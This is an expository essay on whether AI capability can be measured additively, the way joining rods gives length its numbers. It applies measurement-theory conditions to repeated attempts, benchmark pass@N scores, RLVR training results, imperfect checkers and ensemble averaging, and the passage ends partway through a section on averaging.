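# Whether AI capability can be added the way joining rods adds length

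## How joining rods gives length its numbers, and what a similar operation on AI would need

Measurement theory studies how numbers come to represent the properties of things and what conclusions those numbers support. Its standard example is length. Two rods laid end to end in a straight line make a longer rod whose length is the sum of the two. Mass, duration and electric charge behave in the same way. Theorists call such attributes extensive, and they use the term concatenation for the act of combining two objects into a third. Laying rods end to end is concatenation, and so is putting two weights in the same pan of a balance.

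A developer may report that an artificial intelligence (AI) system answers 70% of the questions on a test, and people readily describe one system as twice as capable as another, or count ten copies of a system as ten times as capable as one. "Twice as long" has a definite meaning because two equal rods joined end to end are twice as long as either one. "Twice as capable" would have the same kind of meaning if some operation on AI systems did for capability what joining rods does for length. Candidates include letting a system try a problem many times, having several systems work together, stringing short tasks into long ones, and using more computing power. The theory of length, developed between 1887 and 1951, gives exact conditions for judging whether any of these qualifies.

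### Two equations

Comparing rods takes no numbers. Place two rods side by side, line them up at one end and see which reaches further at the other. In the notation of Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, a ≿ b means that rod a reaches at least as far as rod b, and a ∘ b is the rod that results from joining them. To measure length is to find a rule f that gives every rod a positive number so that two equations hold:

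f(a) ≥ f(b) if and only if a ≿ b

f(a ∘ b) = f(a) + f(b)

The top line requires longer rods to get larger numbers, and the bottom line requires the number for two joined rods to be the sum of their separate numbers. A rule for assigning numbers that meets both conditions is an additive representation of length.

Numbering five rods 1 to 5 from shortest to longest preserves their order, but so does numbering them 2, 3, 50, 51 and 900. Only the sum equation, which requires the number for two joined rods to equal the sum of their separate numbers, rules out nearly all of these assignments. It applies only because rods can be joined.

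In 1887, Hermann von Helmholtz, a German physician and physicist, worked out what must be true of objects for their numbers to add when the objects are joined. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, credit him with showing that some physically plausible assumptions guarantee an additive representation, and that any two such representations differ only by a constant factor. The mathematician Otto Hölder published an improved version in 1901. Diez (1997), in *A Hundred Years of Numbers*, dates the mature theory to a 1951 paper by Patrick Suppes, which contained one theorem that the numbers exist and another on how much freedom remains in choosing them.

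### The conditions that rods satisfy

In the table, ≻ means "strictly longer than" and ~ means "exactly as long as".

| Condition | In symbols | With rods |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | a ≿ b and b ≿ c give a ≿ c; for any two rods, a ≿ b or b ≿ a | If the broom reaches as far as the cane and the cane as far as the ruler, the broom reaches as far as the ruler. Any two rods side by side give a verdict, ties included. |
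| Commutativity | a ∘ b ~ b ∘ a | Red rod then blue rod reaches as far as blue then red. |
| Associativity | (a ∘ b) ∘ c ~ a ∘ (b ∘ c) | Glue the first two rods and add the third, or glue the last two and put the first in front: the length is the same. |
| Monotonicity | a ≿ b if and only if a ∘ c ≿ b ∘ c | Fix equal broom handles to the ends of two rods, and the rod that reached further still does. |
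| Positivity | a ∘ b ≻ a and a ∘ b ≻ b | A joined pair outreaches each of its parts. |
| Solvability | if a ≻ b, then a ≻ b ∘ c for some c | When one rod sticks out beyond another, some rod is short enough to fit in the gap. |
| Archimedean condition | for any a and b, some number of copies of a, joined, reaches at least as far as b | Enough matchsticks in a row outreach a flagpole. |

Together these conditions guarantee an additive representation. Most of them also follow from one, which matters more for testing. If the two equations hold, a ∘ b and b ∘ a have the same sum, so they are equally long, and so are the two groupings in associativity. Adding f(c) to both sides of an inequality doesn't change its direction, which gives monotonicity. The sum of two positive numbers exceeds each of them, which gives positivity, and enough copies of any positive number exceed any other, which gives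 the Archimedean condition. Narens and Luce call conditions that follow from an additive representation necessary. One clean violation of a necessary condition shows that no additive representation exists for that order and that way of joining.

Solvability is a different kind of condition, which Narens and Luce class as structural. It concerns whether the collection contains a wide enough range of rods. A box of three rods may contain none that equals the difference in length between two of them, but their lengths still add.

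Real comparisons are less precise than those in the table. An observer who misses differences under a millimetre may find b equal to c and c equal to d, but still see that b is longer than d. No numbers can match these results, because b and d would need the same number even though b is longer. Diez reports that Suppes saw this difficulty in his own axioms. It also arises for AI systems with close test scores, where chance can decide which system scores higher.

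Joining also has limits. Rods join properly only on a flat surface, which always has an edge, and a balance collapses under enough weight. Theorists therefore extended the theory to operations that apply only to some pairs of objects. Narens and Luce single out probability, where the chances of two events add only when the events cannot both happen, and no chance exceeds 1. An operation on AI that added capability only within limits could still qualify, provided someone stated the limits beforehand.

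### A ruler made of copies

Joining exact copies of a one-millimetre rod, first two, then three, then four and so on, produces what Luce and Suppes call a standard sequence. The marks on an ordinary ruler are one example. To measure a rod b, we lay it along the sequence. If it reaches past the 480th mark but stops short of the 481st, additivity implies that f(b), the number assigned to b, is between 480 and 481 times the number assigned to the small rod. Starting with a shorter rod narrows this interval, and we can make it as narrow as we like. The Archimedean condition ensures that the sequence eventually passes b, and positivity ensures that every later length in the sequence is also greater than b.

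The only free choice is the number for the starting rod. If we assign 1 to the millimetre rod, b comes to about 480. Assigning 0.1 instead makes b about 48, which is its length in centimetres. Every other rod's number changes by the same factor, so the ratio between two rods never changes. If b takes 480 copies of the millimetre rod and c takes 240, b is twice as long as c in any unit. "Twice as long" means that b reaches exactly as far as c joined to an equal copy of c, which is a fact about the rods that involves no numbers.

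The copies must be separate objects because, as the philosopher Carl Hempel pointed out in 1952 (recounted by Diez), many ways of combining do not let an object combine with itself. Anyone can make a perfect copy of an AI model, but the copy may repeat the original's mistakes. If it does, it is doubtful whether adding the copy increases capability the way adding a second rod increases length.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

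In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (Marichal, 2009) gives the usual definitions with everyday examples.

On an ordinal scale, the numbers can change in any way that keeps their order. A city that grades its air from 1 for unhealthy to 5 for excellent could use 1, 7, 8, 15 and 23 instead without losing information. On an interval scale, the numbers can change only from x to rx + s, with r positive, so both the unit and the zero are conventions. For example, 9x/5 + 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. On a ratio scale, the numbers can change only from x to rx, as when multiplying by 2.2 converts kilograms to pounds. The ruler argument shows that length is on a ratio scale.

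A statement is meaningful, in Marichal's sense, if no permitted change of scale changes whether it is true. "Today's 20 degrees Celsius is twice yesterday's 10" is not meaningful, because the same temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees in Fahrenheit. "The rise from 10 to 20 equals the rise from 20 to 30" is meaningful, because both rises are 18 degrees Fahrenheit. Everyday temperature also has no operation like joining rods, since pouring together two equally warm cups of water doesn't make the water warmer. Averaging operations in general are idempotent, meaning that combining equal values gives the same value.

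A scale's type depends on the facts its numbers represent, so its designer cannot make it a ratio scale by calling it one. Narens and Luce make this criticism of Stevens himself, whose method for measuring sensations produced orderly numbers but no proof that their ratios meant anything.

### Scores that do not add

Suppose two unrelated sources of noise each measure 60 decibels. Together they measure about 63 decibels rather than 120. The intensities of the two sounds add, and a decibel reading is ten times the logarithm of intensity relative to a fixed reference. Sixty decibels is a million times the reference intensity, so two such sources make two million, and ten times the logarithm of two million is about 63. Eddon, in *Intrinsic Explanations and Numerical Representations*, mentions decibels and earthquake magnitudes as perfectly good scales that are not additive.

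A theorem of the mathematician János Aczél shows how general this is. Let F(x, y) be the score of a combination whose parts score x and y. Suppose that F is continuous, that it is associative, and that raising either part's score always raises the result. Then there is a continuous rescaling g, which either always rises or always falls, such that

g(F(x, y)) = g(x) + g(y)

Conversely, every operation that comes from addition by such a rescaling has those three properties, as *On noncontinuous bisymmetric strictly monotone operations* (2026) sets out. *Lattices and Their Consistent Quantification* (2017) calls changing the scale this way "regraduate". For decibels, g turns the reading back into intensity.

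If two AI systems that each score 60% don't score 120% as a pair, we can't conclude anything about whether capability can be added. We need to check whether the way their scores combine has the properties the theorem assumes. Taking the better of two scores is continuous and associative, but raising the lower score slightly doesn't change the result, so the theorem doesn't apply. No useful rescaling g could make these scores add either, because the better of x and x is x, so g(x) + g(x) = g(x), which means g(x) is zero for every x.

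Tests with a ceiling cause a different problem. Marichal's example is the bounded sum, which adds two scores and caps the total at 1. It works like ordinary addition until the total reaches the cap, after which further increases don't show. If someone studied only combinations near the cap, the test would make it look as if adding a better partner made no difference.

Positivity also needs a separate check, because the theorem does not guarantee it. Two success rates of 0.9 multiply to give 0.81. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, but the logarithms are negative, and the combination ranks below both of its parts. The general result in *Aczélian n-ary semigroups* (2011) allows scales like this, on which every number is negative. Flipping the sign makes the numbers positive, but then a larger number means a worse system.

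Writing F(x, y) also assumes that the score of a combination depends only on the two individual scores. This holds for rods, because a wooden rod and a steel rod of equal length are interchangeable in any row. It is doubtful that AI systems with equal scores are interchangeable in this way, and this would have to be tested.

### Rods at right angles

Even for length, rods could have been joined differently. The philosopher Brian Ellis asked in 1960, and again in a 1966 book, why rods should go end to end. They could instead be placed at right angles, with the distance between their free ends taken as the combined length. Two one-inch rods would then produce a length of √2 inches, about 1.41. Inches do not add under this operation, but their squares do, by Pythagoras's theorem. As Eddon explains, Ellis therefore proposed "dinches", short for diagonal inches, in which a rod of n inches measures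 n² dinches. Rods of three and four inches measure 9 and 16 dinches, and joined at right angles they span five inches, which is 25 dinches.

Joining rods at right angles satisfies every condition in the table. In its standard sequence, two copies of a one-inch rod reach 1.41 inches, three reach 1.73 and four reach 2. A two-inch rod is therefore four times as long as a one-inch rod by this method, and twice as long by the ordinary one. Both methods put the rods in the same order, but what counts as "twice as long" depends on how the rods are joined.

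Ellis concluded that only convenience favours the ordinary way. Eddon agrees that the choice of numbers is a convention. A person who joins rods end to end can still record the results in dinches by replacing addition with the rule (√n + √m)², under which 1 and 1 make 4. Diez similarly observes that exponentials turn the sum rule for rods into a multiplication rule. But the choice of numbers does not affect which rod results from each way of joining, and Eddon faults Ellis for inferring that these facts are conventional because the numbers are.

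Bozin (1998), in *Alternative combining operations in extensive measurement*, goes further and denies that joining rods at right angles is an alternative way to combine lengths. A thesis on the same dispute, *Alternative Scales for Extensive Measurement* (1993), grants that the operation meets the formal conditions but argues that it would measure a quantity other than length. The thesis also holds that a physics written in dinches would break accepted invariance principles and need new ones, so there are empirical reasons for laying rods end to end, as well as convenience.

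Length appears in so many physical laws that an odd way of joining rods soon causes problems elsewhere in physics. AI capability has no comparable body of laws. Two people who combine AI systems in different ways could each obtain a consistent scale and still disagree about whether one system is twice as capable as another, with little beyond their own choice of operation to settle the disagreement.

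### What there is to join in AI

In AI, a model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data, and a language model is one that takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, so it can carry out a task in many steps. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and a benchmark score is usually the share of tasks a system gets right.

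Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, applies the theory of measuring rods to AI systems. The paper starts with the relation "at least as capable as" between systems on a stated set of tasks. This relation orders systems by capability, just as seeing which rod reaches further orders rods by length. The definition must include the test conditions, because the same model may do better with more time or better tools.

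Whether the relation is a weak order depends on how one defines it. Perrier warns that it may be incomplete, since one system can do better on some tasks and worse on others, and that it may not be transitive. For example, three systems might rank A, B, C from best to worst on one task, B, C, A on a second, and C, A, B on a third. If the system that wins on more tasks ranks higher, then A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. Ranking by total score avoids this cycle, because numbers can always be put in order. But it requires deciding how much each task counts, and a different decision may reverse the ranking.

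Perrier also sorts AI measurements by scale type. Leaderboard positions are ordinal. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate ability and difficulty from patterns of right and wrong answers. A capability score from one of these models would be interval at best, with an arbitrary zero. Training time, energy use and parameter count are on ratio scales, and all three measure what goes into a system.

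Others have tried to build ratio scales for ability or for the demands of tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) presents scales of task demand designed as ratio scales, with a zero for "no demand", although the marking guides assign only whole levels from 0 to 5. A ratio scale needs a true zero, but having one does not show that level 4 is twice level 2. For that, the doubling would have to represent some fact about the tasks. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) includes a check of whether its ability scale is a ratio scale. Its ability measure depends on a reference machine, a language model that sets the difficulty of each item. If the scale is a ratio scale, changing the reference machine should multiply all abilities by the same factor and add no offset. Correlation alone cannot confirm this, because two sets of numbers can correlate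 perfectly even when there is an offset between them.

Four kinds of things in AI can be joined. Attempts join when the same model tries a problem several times and a checker, a procedure that tests whether an attempt is correct, picks out a success. Systems join when two models or agents produce one answer together. Tasks join when one begins where another ends, so two one-hour tasks make a two-hour task. Resources join by accumulating, and the main one is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model.

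In some of these cases, the things being joined are not the things ranked by capability. Two systems that work together form a system, which can take the same benchmark as its members. Two tasks form a task, which has a length and a difficulty but no capability, so we need another rule to relate tasks to systems, such as measuring each system by the longest task it can finish. Compute is easy to add, since 10²⁰ operations followed by another 10²⁰ make 2 × 10²⁰. Perrier cautiously suggests "an additive or at least monotonic combination property" for resource use, but does not extend the suggestion to capability. Perrier leaves open whether capabilities scale in step with features of the underlying model, so doubling the compute is not evidence that the resulting capability has doubled.

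### Four questions for every candidate

The conditions on rods turn into questions that an experiment can answer.

1. Is the result comparable on the same order? A model with ten attempts and a model with one attempt are working under different conditions. The capability order has to cover both before anyone can say that one has more than the other.
2. Is the result more than either part? This is positivity. A pair of systems that does worse than its better member fails, even if it improves greatly on the weaker one.
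3. Can equals be swapped? By monotonicity, two systems that are equal in the order must be equally good partners for any third.
4. Does the grouping matter? Four agents who work as two pairs and then pool their results should do as well as three who pool theirs and then take in the fourth. Averages fail here: average 0 with 0 and the result with 8, and the answer is 4, but average 0 with the average of 0 and 8, and it is 2.

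The order in which a and b are combined needs no separate test, because commutativity follows from the other conditions. *Aczélian n-ary semigroups* notes that Aczél's theorem does not need to assume it. The Archimedean condition requires that enough copies of a weaker system together exceed any stronger one. Luce and Suppes say that this condition cannot be tested directly, but a plateau can still count against it. If adding copies of a weak system brings the total closer and closer to some level without passing it, and another system is above that level, then no number of copies of the weak system will match the stronger one.

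The hardest condition to meet is probably that replacing a system with an equally capable one must leave the combined capability unchanged. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and a perfect checker that accepts a correct answer from either system in a pair. Systems A and B solve the same 60 tasks. System C also solves 60, made up of the 40 that A fails and 20 others. B and C rank equally, but A and B together solve 60 tasks, while A and C together solve all 100. Rescaling the scores can't fix this, because any function that computes a pair's score from the two individual scores would have to give both 60 and 100 for the same inputs. An additive scale might still work on a narrower domain. The number of solved tasks adds for systems that have no solved task in common, just as probabilities add for mutually exclusive events.

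Specialists in mental testing have tried to combine people's abilities in a similar way to joining rods. The physicist Norman Campbell held that measurement from first principles needs an operation like the joining of rods, though later theorists disputed this. *Rasch Model derived from Campbell Concatenation* addresses this need as the "concatenate heads" requirement, and *Fundamental Measurement* describes a procedure in which two people work independently on the same test item until they agree on an answer. Their joint ability, relative to the difficulty of the item, is the sum of their separate abilities.

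In the Rasch model, a standard model of test results, the logarithm of a person's odds of success is the person's ability minus the item's difficulty. If two people independently give the same answer to an item with only one right and one wrong answer, they are either both right or both wrong. The odds that their shared answer is right are therefore the product of their separate odds, so the logarithms of their odds add. If each person succeeds 80% of the time, each has odds of 4 to 1, and an answer they agree on has odds of 16 to 1, which means it is right 94% of the time.

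On a single item, this operation passes the tests for swapping and grouping because multiplication does. It passes the test for positivity only when both people are more likely to be right than wrong. Two people who each succeed 40% of the time reach the right answer together only 31% of the time. The pair also doesn't have one ability across items. If both partners have ability 1, they perform like a single person of ability 2 on an item of difficulty 0, ability 1 on an item of difficulty 1, and ability 0 on an item of difficulty 2. The multiplication also requires the two people's answers to be independent. Two people who have learned the same wrong rule agree at once on a wrong answer, and two copies of one model may do so too.

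## Repeated attempts with a perfect checker

A perfect checker accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one, so one correct attempt is enough and the attempts need not agree. Programs that verify formal mathematical proofs step by step come close to this. With such a checker, repeated attempts at a single task combine almost exactly like rods laid end to end. The comparison fails for a benchmark because its score averages over tasks of different difficulty.

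### Attempts at one task

Suppose one attempt solves a task with chance p, and a second, independent attempt solves it with chance q. Together they fail only if both fail, which happens with chance (1 − p)(1 − q). The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

p ∘ q = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − pq

The chances themselves do not add, since two attempts at 50% succeed together 75% of the time. But failure chances multiply, so their logarithms add. If we define

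s(p) = −ln(1 − p)

then s(p ∘ q) = s(p) + s(q), with no approximation. An attempt at 50% has an s of 0.69, and an attempt at 75% has exactly twice that. This is a rescaling of the kind that Aczél's theorem guarantees.

Here we join blocks of attempts, such as one attempt by model A or five by model B. Joining two blocks makes another block, and we can rank all blocks by their chance of solving the task. If every chance is strictly between 0 and 1, all the conditions on rods hold for blocks too. The failure chance of a joined block is the product of its parts' failure chances, which is the same in any order or grouping, so joining is commutative and associative. Adding the same block to two others multiplies both failure chances by the same positive number, so the better block stays better, as monotonicity requires. Every extra attempt lowers the chance of failure, which gives positivity.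 The Archimedean condition also holds, since even 459 attempts with a 1% chance each beat a single attempt with a 99% chance. Solvability requires blocks small enough to fit any gap, and we can make them with coin flips. For example, making an attempt with a 10% chance of success only if a coin lands heads gives a 5% chance overall.

On this task, one model is then twice as capable as another if it needs half as many attempts for the same chance of success. For example, five attempts at a 75% success rate and ten attempts at 50% both give a 99.9% chance of at least one success. By the same measure, a model with a 99% success rate is twice as capable as one with 90%, and a model with 2% is very nearly twice as capable as one with 1%. Changing the base of the logarithm changes only the unit of s, so s is on a ratio scale.

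All of this requires independent attempts. A language model that starts afresh can answer the same question differently because it chooses its words partly at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how much. The tendency of copies to repeat the original's mistakes, discussed earlier, is not a problem here. A model that nearly always makes the same mistake on a task has a low p on that task, and each new attempt adds the same small amount. But if an agent reads its failed attempts before trying again, the attempts are not independent, because its later chances depend on what it did earlier.

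In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked the single-task rule on 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as repeated multiplication implies. This confirms the arithmetic but is a weak test of it, because the attempts were independent by design.

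### No chance and certainty

An attempt with p = 0 adds nothing to any block, so positivity fails, and no number of such attempts can match even one attempt with p > 0. The theory of length avoids the same problem by excluding rods of zero length, and we can likewise exclude attempts with p = 0.

It is hard to know when an attempt is hopeless, though. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model that gives every possible text some probability would solve every problem with unlimited attempts. In the paper's experiments, the Pythia models, a family of small language models, solved no problems in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. But 10,000 failures in a row are compatible with a success chance of about 3 in 10,000 on each attempt.

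A different problem arises at p = 1, where s is infinite and monotonicity fails. Joining any attempt to one that is certain to succeed gives certain success, so a 20% attempt and an 80% attempt become equally good once each is joined to a certain one. Speeds in special relativity behave similarly. Combining any speed with the speed of light gives the speed of light, but speeds below that limit can be rescaled so that they add exactly. Narens and Luce credit Luce and Marley (1969) with extending the theory to operations that apply only to some pairs, and this extension covers attributes with an upper bound. Certainty can be treated as such a bound and excluded from the addition rule, while s still adds for probabilities below 1.

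A model with no randomness either always succeeds or always fails on any given task, so a second attempt never helps and the operation is idempotent.

### From one task to a benchmark

Suppose a benchmark has K tasks and a model solves task k with chance p_k on one attempt. All of N independent attempts fail on that task with chance (1 − p_k)^N. Averaging the chance of at least one success over the tasks gives the expected share of tasks solved:

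pass@N = (1/K) Σ_k [1 − (1 − p_k)^N]

Researchers call this pass@N, or coverage. To estimate it, they usually make a larger number n of attempts per task, count the correct ones, and calculate how often N attempts picked at random from those n would include a correct one. Putting the observed success rate into the formula instead gives estimates that are too low on average.

In a hypothetical comparison, model A has a 0.9 chance per attempt of solving each task in one half of the set, and it never solves the rest. Model B has a 0.3 chance per attempt of solving each task in the whole set.

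| Attempts | Half that A can solve | Other half | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A once | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| B once | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| A twice | 99% | 0% | 49.5% |
| B twice | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| A once, B once | 93% | 30% | 61.5% |

A leads by 15 points on one attempt, but B leads on two. This violates monotonicity, which requires A joined with A to rank above B joined with A if A ranks above B. The scores for those pairs are 49.5% and 61.5%. The Archimedean condition also fails, because A never gets past 50% however many attempts it makes, while B reaches 97% in ten. Rescaling the scores can't help, because it keeps their order, and the order changes between one attempt and two.

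Addition still works within each row of tasks. Every model has a list of s values, one per task, and joining two blocks adds their lists entry by entry. But this doesn't provide a single additive number that ranks models as the benchmark does. Summing the entries gives an additive number, but it ranks models by their chance of solving at least one task in the set. If the benchmark had just one task of each kind, that chance would be 90% for A and 51% for B. That chance might matter to someone who needs only one way into a computer network, but a benchmark score normally measures something else.

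The additive measure would still work for the benchmark's own ranking in one special case. If one model's s were twice another's on every task, it would need half as many attempts to reach any given score. The two models' scores, plotted against the number of attempts on a logarithmic axis, would form curves of the same shape, with one shifted sideways. Brown and colleagues found roughly this pattern among models of the same family on the same benchmark, so within such a family "twice as capable" has an approximate meaning. That meaning is limited, because two models can have matching curves while succeeding on different tasks, and then they are not interchangeable as partners for a third.

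Real models share many of their failures. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found a correlation of 0.80 between the per-problem success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH. Splitting attempts between them raised the score by 1.6 points, whereas a calculation that assumed independent failures predicted a gain of 5. Even with 175 agent systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, 26 of its 500 tasks remained unsolved.

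### Why the gains slow down

Each attempt at a single task reduces the remaining chance of failure by the same fraction. On a benchmark of mixed difficulty, that fraction shrinks with repeated attempts, because the model solves the easy tasks early and the remaining tasks are increasingly those it has little chance of solving. The benchmark score therefore improves more slowly than the chance of solving a single task with the same average success rate.

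In Iyengar's analysis, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, three attempts would solve 61% of them and ten would solve 96%. The measured success rates give only 61% after ten attempts, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, report a still sharper slowdown across 13 open models of 3 to 20 billion parameters. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, the average score rose from 34.3% for one attempt to 54.4% for thirty. If the problems had been equally hard and the models equally able, two attempts would have been enough to exceed 54.4%. On ARC-Challenge, which contains science questions, thirty attempts raised the score only from 83.1% to 88.4%. The models ran at a low temperature and had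 to give the answer before any explanation, and both conditions probably made repeated answers more alike. The paper also shows that as N grows, pass@N approaches the share of tasks on which p is above zero.

The gains can still be large in absolute terms. Brown and colleagues tested models from 2024 on five benchmarks, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software problems, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, where they stopped. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. On CodeContests, the small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000.

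Their curves often followed a power law, which Schaeffer and colleagues set out to explain, since each separate problem follows an exponential. For a large number of attempts the law amounts to this:

share of tasks still unsolved after N attempts ≈ a × N^(−b)

After N attempts, the unsolved tasks are mostly those with a success chance below about 1/N, so the curve depends on how many tasks have very small chances. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the curve follows a power law with exponent b if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of tasks with success chance p behaves like p^(b−1) near p = 0. The Pythia models' observed success rates on MATH fit such a distribution.

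On one task with p = 0.1, about seven more attempts halve the chance of failure, however many have gone before. On a benchmark, the proportional drop in the share of unsolved tasks depends on the factor by which the number of attempts grows, rather than on how many are added. With b = 0.5, halving that share takes four times as many attempts, and halving it again takes sixteen times the original number.

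### Training that reverses the order

Models A and B have close counterparts in practice. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts training problems, a checker marks the answers, and training makes successful answers more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original "base" models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

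The distribution of success rates explains the crossing. After training, more problems had success rates near 100%, but more also had a rate of zero, so the trained model was more like A. A model that had learned from a stronger model's written solutions stayed above the base model throughout the range tested, so not every kind of training produces a crossing there.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Others dispute this, in part because a model can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, which changes the result of comparing base and trained models on five mathematics benchmarks. But another language model judged the reasoning, and it can also make mistakes.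 Yue and colleagues had checked the hardest solved problems in GSM8K by hand and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 with the base model and 23 of 25 with the trained one. They also found the reversal in programming, where guesses almost never pass a full set of tests.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the reversal but interpret it differently. They argue that pass@256 saturates quickly, because a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts will almost certainly solve it within 256. Further training on that problem therefore cannot raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH for 20 passes through the data. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two other benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256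 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more went from solved to unsolved. Some of these changes could be luck, since a problem with a 1 in 500 chance of being solved on each attempt goes unsolved in 256 attempts about 60% of the time. The other experiment, which trained only on problems with no observed success, is more persuasive because pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The reversal therefore depends on which problems are used in training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly distinguishes easy problems, which benefit when training concentrates a model's answers, from borderline ones, which need variety.

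On factual questions the curves may not cross at all. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that trained models lead clearly up to 64 attempts and that the gap narrows by 256, the largest number measured.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) models this mathematically, using the same quantity, −ln(1 − p), for each task. In the model, training shifts probability among strategies that serve many tasks. If each strategy is the only one that solves certain tasks, every gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on some task. If success rates fall on the hardest tasks, the base model must overtake the trained one given enough attempts. The result depends on that assumption about strategies. If one strategy is at least as good as all others on every task, training can improve performance on every task at once.

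Liu also gives an upper limit on how many times two pass@N curves can cross. For each p from 0 to 1, the limit uses the share of tasks on which each model's success rate is at most p. The curves cross at most as many times as the difference between these shares, first model minus second, changes sign as p rises. For models A and B, the difference is +0.5 below p = 0.3 and −0.5 from there to 0.9. It changes sign only once, so B stays ahead after overtaking A. Curves for other pairs can cross repeatedly, and Liu constructs examples with up to six crossings.

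Resolving the dispute over whether RLVR adds new reasoning would not solve the measurement problem. If the two models' success curves cross even once as the number of attempts increases, that violates monotonicity, regardless of which model reasons better.

### Checkers that make mistakes

Most checkers are imperfect, and wrongly rejecting a correct answer has a very different effect from accepting a wrong one. If a checker never accepts a wrong answer but accepts a correct one only with chance t, each attempt succeeds with chance tp instead of p. The quantity −ln(1 − tp) still adds across attempts, and the model just needs more of them. Wrong rejections are common. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems rejected solutions that the benchmark lists as correct.

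Accepting wrong answers does more damage. Let c be the chance that an attempt is correct and accepted, and let a be the chance that the checker accepts it at all, right or wrong. If the system submits one accepted answer at random, Iyengar's formula gives

chance of success after N attempts = (c/a) × [1 − (1 − a)^N]

More attempts bring the bracket closer to 1, but the success rate never exceeds c/a, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose p = 0.3 and the checker accepts all correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The success rate then cannot exceed 81%. Ten attempts succeed 80% of the time, compared with 97% with a perfect checker. On a harder task with p = 0.05, the same checker limits the success rate to 34%. The loss from using an imperfect checker is at most N times the rate at which it accepts wrong answers, so the loss is small when there are few attempts.

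In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured such ceilings in programming. They used the original tests of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the checker, and much larger sets of tests to determine which solutions were correct. Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. Several weak models therefore could not match one attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. Tasks with poor tests caused most of this effect, so better tests would raise the ceilings.

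They then weighed the harm of accepting wrong programs against the benefit of accepting correct ones. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even if computing was free. This is because later attempts are mostly on hard tasks, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. If the harm is great enough, the best number of attempts is zero.

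Stronger models' mistakes are also harder for tests to catch. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accept 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This is consistent with the finding of Stroebl and colleagues because a strong model makes fewer mistakes, so most of its accepted programs are still correct.

An imperfect checker can break positivity on a single task. In Iyengar's data, language models acting as judges accepted about half of the wrong answers to a set of MATH problems. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and half of all wrong ones, and we choose at random when it accepts two answers. If a model that is right 90% of the time makes one attempt, adding one attempt by a model that is right 10% of the time lowers the success rate from 90% to 70.5%.

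## Voting, averaging and merging models

Most questions have no perfect checker, so a system with several candidate answers needs a rule for reducing them to one. The usual rule is a vote for questions with a fixed set of possible answers and an average for numerical estimates. A majority vote requires an answer to get more than half the votes, while a plurality vote takes the most common answer. Developers can also merge models before using them to answer questions, by averaging their weights, the numbers in a network that training adjusts.

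All three methods stop resembling the joining of rods as soon as the members are copies of one another.

### What an average can measure

Averaging an estimate with a copy of itself gives the same estimate, and averaging the weights of two identical networks gives the same network. Both operations are idempotent, so they violate positivity, the requirement that a combination exceed each of its parts. Copies of one system therefore cannot form a ruler as copies of a small rod can, because no number of them ever matches a better system.

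Averaging probabilities has a similar limit. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and an ensemble (a group of models that answers as one) can average these probabilities before drawing a word at random. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) points out that picking one of the models at random and drawing from it alone gives each word the same chance. On a question with a one-word answer, the ensemble's success rate therefore always falls between those of its best and worst members. For example, an equal blend of a model that succeeds 80% of the time and one that succeeds 60% of the time succeeds 70% of the time.

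Averaging does have a measurement theory of its own. In 1959 the statistician Johann Pfanzagl studied operations that need not be associative but satisfy a condition called bisymmetry:

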